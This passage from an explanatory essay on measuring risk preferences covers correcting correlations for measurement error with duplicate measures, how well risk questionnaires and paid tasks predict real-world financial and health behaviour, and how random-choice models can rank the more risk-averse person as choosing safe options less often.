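Xₐ = X* + error a, and X_b = X* + error b.

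If the two errors are unrelated to each other and to X*, the only thing the answers share is X*. Their covariance, a measure of how far they vary together, is therefore equal to the variance of X*. With two answers to a second task, Yₐ and Y_b, the corrected correlation is

Cov(X, Y) / √(Cov(Xₐ, X_b) × Cov(Yₐ, Y_b)).

An ordinary correlation comes out too low because it divides by the total variation in the answers, including the errors. Gillen and colleagues correct for this by using each answer as a statistical stand-in (an instrumental variable) for its duplicate, then pooling the results. Averaging the two answers would remove only some of the error. In the example above, averaging would raise the correlation from 0.5 to about 0.67, while their method would raise it to 1.

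They applied the method to 819 students, mostly using tasks similar to those already described. The investment task was a version of Gneezy and Potters's game, and the coin-flip menu asked students to pick one of six gambles.

| Measures compared | Raw correlation | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Investment task and coin-flip menu | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| Investment task and self-rated willingness to take risks | 0.26 | 0.40 |
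| Coin-flip menu and self-rating | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Choice list and coin-flip menu | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Choice list and investment task | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Choice list and self-rating | 0.13 | 0.19 |

Correcting for random error raised every correlation between tasks by roughly half or more, but only one exceeded 0.5. Random error therefore explains some of the disagreement between tasks but leaves much of it unexplained.

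The correction can matter a lot when researchers use a risk measure to explain something else. In the same research, men were 19 percentage points more likely than women to choose to compete in a tournament. The gap fell to 11 points after controlling for performance and for single measures of risk aversion and overconfidence. Correcting the controls with duplicate measures reduced it to less than 1 point. A researcher using only the single measures would have concluded that men like competition more, when the difference may come from risk attitudes and confidence.

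Bokern, Linde and colleagues (2023), in *The Convergent and External Validity of Risk Preference Elicitation Methods*, applied the same correction for random error to data from 4,282 Dutch employees and self-employed people. Correlations between three kinds of choice list rose from 0.29–0.45 to 0.60–0.88. Correlations between those lists and a task in which people divided money between an earlier payment and a later, riskier one rose only from 0.20–0.22 to 0.30–0.39. Correlations between the paid tasks and the questionnaires rose from 0.07–0.26 to 0.11–0.39. After the correction, similar tasks seem to measure nearly the same thing, but different kinds of task still do not.

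Bagaïni and colleagues found that reliability explained less than 1% of the variation in how well measures agreed, and concluded that there was little support for the idea that measures disagree mainly because they are unreliable. But this result concerns why some pairs of measures agree better than others. If most behavioural tasks are unreliable, error could lower all their correlations without explaining the differences between them. Applying the formula to the survey averages gives behavioural tasks a corrected correlation of 0.20/0.25, or 0.8. The same rough calculation for Basel and Berlin gives 0.08/0.46, or about 0.17. The survey tasks mostly concerned money, whereas the Basel and Berlin tasks were more varied, which may explain some of the gap.

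Both figures are imprecise because the correction divides by a low reliability, which magnifies any error in the reliability estimate. Frey and colleagues found that this made some corrected correlations implausibly large. The gap between behavioural tasks and the other measures remained after the correction.

The method also assumes that a person's two errors are unrelated. Someone who always switches near the middle of a list makes the same error twice, and the correction treats that habit as part of her preference. Healy therefore repeats Gillen and colleagues' advice to use different amounts in the duplicate lists, make the same row imply a different preference in each, and place the lists in different parts of the experiment.

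Even a high corrected correlation between two lottery tasks does not prove that they measure a taste for risk, because people could be using the same shortcut in both. In Oprea's experiment, people who misvalued lotteries also tended to misvalue the riskless mirrors.

### Predicting behaviour outside the laboratory

Bokern and colleagues also compared their risk measures with seven kinds of real behaviour. Official records showed each household's savings, debts and investments, the share of its financial assets in investments, and whether the participant was self-employed. Participants reported how well they followed advice on social distancing and handwashing during the first COVID-19 lockdown.

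Each of the four questionnaire measures was statistically significantly associated with at least six of the seven behaviours, while none of the paid tasks was associated with more than three, and those associations were generally small. The questionnaires also predicted sizeable differences in behaviour. After correction for measurement error, a person one standard deviation more willing to take financial risks was 11 percentage points more likely to have investments, in a sample where 30% had them.

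Correcting for error made the estimated associations larger but barely changed which ones were statistically significant. Confusion does not seem to explain the tasks' poor results. About 90% of participants answered all the comprehension questions correctly on their first try, and Bokern and colleagues found little evidence that the tasks' complexity was responsible.

People who describe themselves as risk-takers might also exaggerate the risks they take, which would make the two sets of self-reports correlate. This cannot explain the results for savings, investments, debt and self-employment, since those came from records. A person may still base her answer to a question about financial risk on whether she owns shares. Her answer would then summarise her past behaviour rather than reveal a separate preference that caused it.

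Some questionnaires ask how likely people are to do a risky thing, which is very close to asking whether they do it. *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency* reports a study that instead asked people how attracted they were to risk in areas such as health, finance and recreation, and separately measured how often they took risks.

Earlier studies were also less favourable to questionnaires. Bokern and colleagues describe three that compared paid tasks and questionnaires with self-reported behaviour.

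| Study | Participants | Behaviours | Most behaviours significantly related to any one measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galizzi and colleagues (2016) | 661 in the United Kingdom | 8 | 2 |
| Menkhoff and Sakha (2017) | 760 in rural Thailand | 11 | 3 |
| Charness and colleagues (2020) | 1,122 in the Netherlands | 6 | 0 |

These samples were smaller, and none of the studies corrected for measurement error. *How serious is the measurement error problem in risk aversion tasks* reports simulations in which error cut the estimated effect of risk attitude to about half its true size. It could also make a real effect look statistically insignificant, especially in a small sample. Duplicate measures removed the bias in the estimated effect but did not fully solve the problem of missed effects.

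Real behaviour also depends on more than risk preference. People without savings cannot buy shares, however willing they are to take risks, and someone may become self-employed because she cannot find a job. Even a perfect measure of risk preference would therefore predict such outcomes imperfectly. But this limits questionnaires as well as tasks, so it does not explain why the questionnaires did better in the Dutch study.

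If Rabin is right that dislike of large risks hardly affects choices over small sums, the tasks' weak predictions are not surprising. A person's departures from the benchmark would come mostly from error or from how she thinks about small bets, and would contain little information about how she handles large risks.

### When the more risk-averse person chooses the safe option less often

Counting safe choices can rank people incorrectly by risk aversion, even without sampling error. *Risk Aversion Reversals* (Sung and Wincelberg, 2026) shows that standard models of random choice can predict that the more risk-averse of two people will choose the riskier option more often.

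In these models, a person is more likely to choose the option with the higher expected utility, and the probability depends on how much higher it is:

P(safe) = Φ([U(safe) − U(risky)] / σ),

where U is expected utility, σ is the amount of noise and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

Sung and Wincelberg give the example of Anne and Bob, who each value x dollars at x^α/α. α is 0.2 for Anne and 0.7 for Bob, so Anne is more risk-averse. Her choices are also less noisy, with a σ of about 0.71 compared with 1 for Bob. They choose between $14 for certain and an even chance of $6 or $22, which also has an expected value of $14.

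The safe option is better by 0.260 units of utility for Anne and 0.341 for Bob. Dividing by σ gives 0.367 and 0.341, so Anne chooses the safe $14 slightly more often than Bob. With a power function, tripling all the payoffs multiplies the difference in utility by 3^α, which is 1.25 for Anne and 2.16 for Bob. The noise stays the same, so the ratios become 0.457 and 0.735, and Bob now chooses the safe option more often than Anne.

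| | Anne | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Sure sum as good as an even chance of $6 or $22 | $11.98 | $13.25 |
| Chooses $14 over that gamble | 64% | 63% |
| Sure sum as good as an even chance of $18 or $66 | $35.95 | $39.76 |
| Chooses $42 over that gamble | 68% | 77% |

Anne would give up about $6 of expected value to avoid the larger gamble, while Bob would give up only about $2. A researcher who counted safe choices at the higher stakes would still rank Bob as more cautious. The order changes once the stakes are about 16% above the original ones.

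Sung and Wincelberg prove that if two people have power functions with different exponents, such a reversal must occur for some pair of options, however much noise each person has. This is true even if the noise changes from one choice to another, as long as it is similar for similar choices. The result also applies to constant absolute risk aversion, the other function researchers most often use.

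The cause is the way the two curves flatten as payoffs grow. When two options have the same expected value, the advantage of the safer one depends on the curvature of the utility function, u″. For Anne and Bob, the ratio of Bob's curvature to Anne's is

(0.3/0.8) × x^0.5,

which grows without limit as x rises. At high enough payoffs, choosing the riskier option costs Bob so many more units of utility than it costs Anne that no fixed difference in noise can make up for it. Sung and Wincelberg prove that reversals are unavoidable whenever this ratio has no upper limit. They recommend functions for which it does, such as a mixture of two power functions. Reversals can still happen with those functions if the more risk-averse person is much noisier, but the utility functions no longer make them inevitable.

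The models predict these reversals, but real people may not behave this way. As evidence against the models, Sung and Wincelberg cite an experiment by David Bruner (2017) in which more risk-averse people were less likely to choose the riskier of two options with the same expected value. A researcher who fits such a model to choices at one level of stakes may therefore make poor predictions at another, or estimate that Bob is less risk-averse than Anne although he chose the safe option more often.

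If the models are right, however, two tasks with different stakes can rank the same people in opposite orders even when nobody's preferences have changed. Repeating the questions would not correct this, because Bob would still choose the safe $42 more often than Anne if they each faced the choice a thousand times.

Researchers can avoid the problem by varying the sure amount to find each person's indifference point, which doesn't depend on the amount of noise. For the larger gamble, Anne's indifference point would be $35.95 and Bob's would be $39.76, which puts them in the right order.
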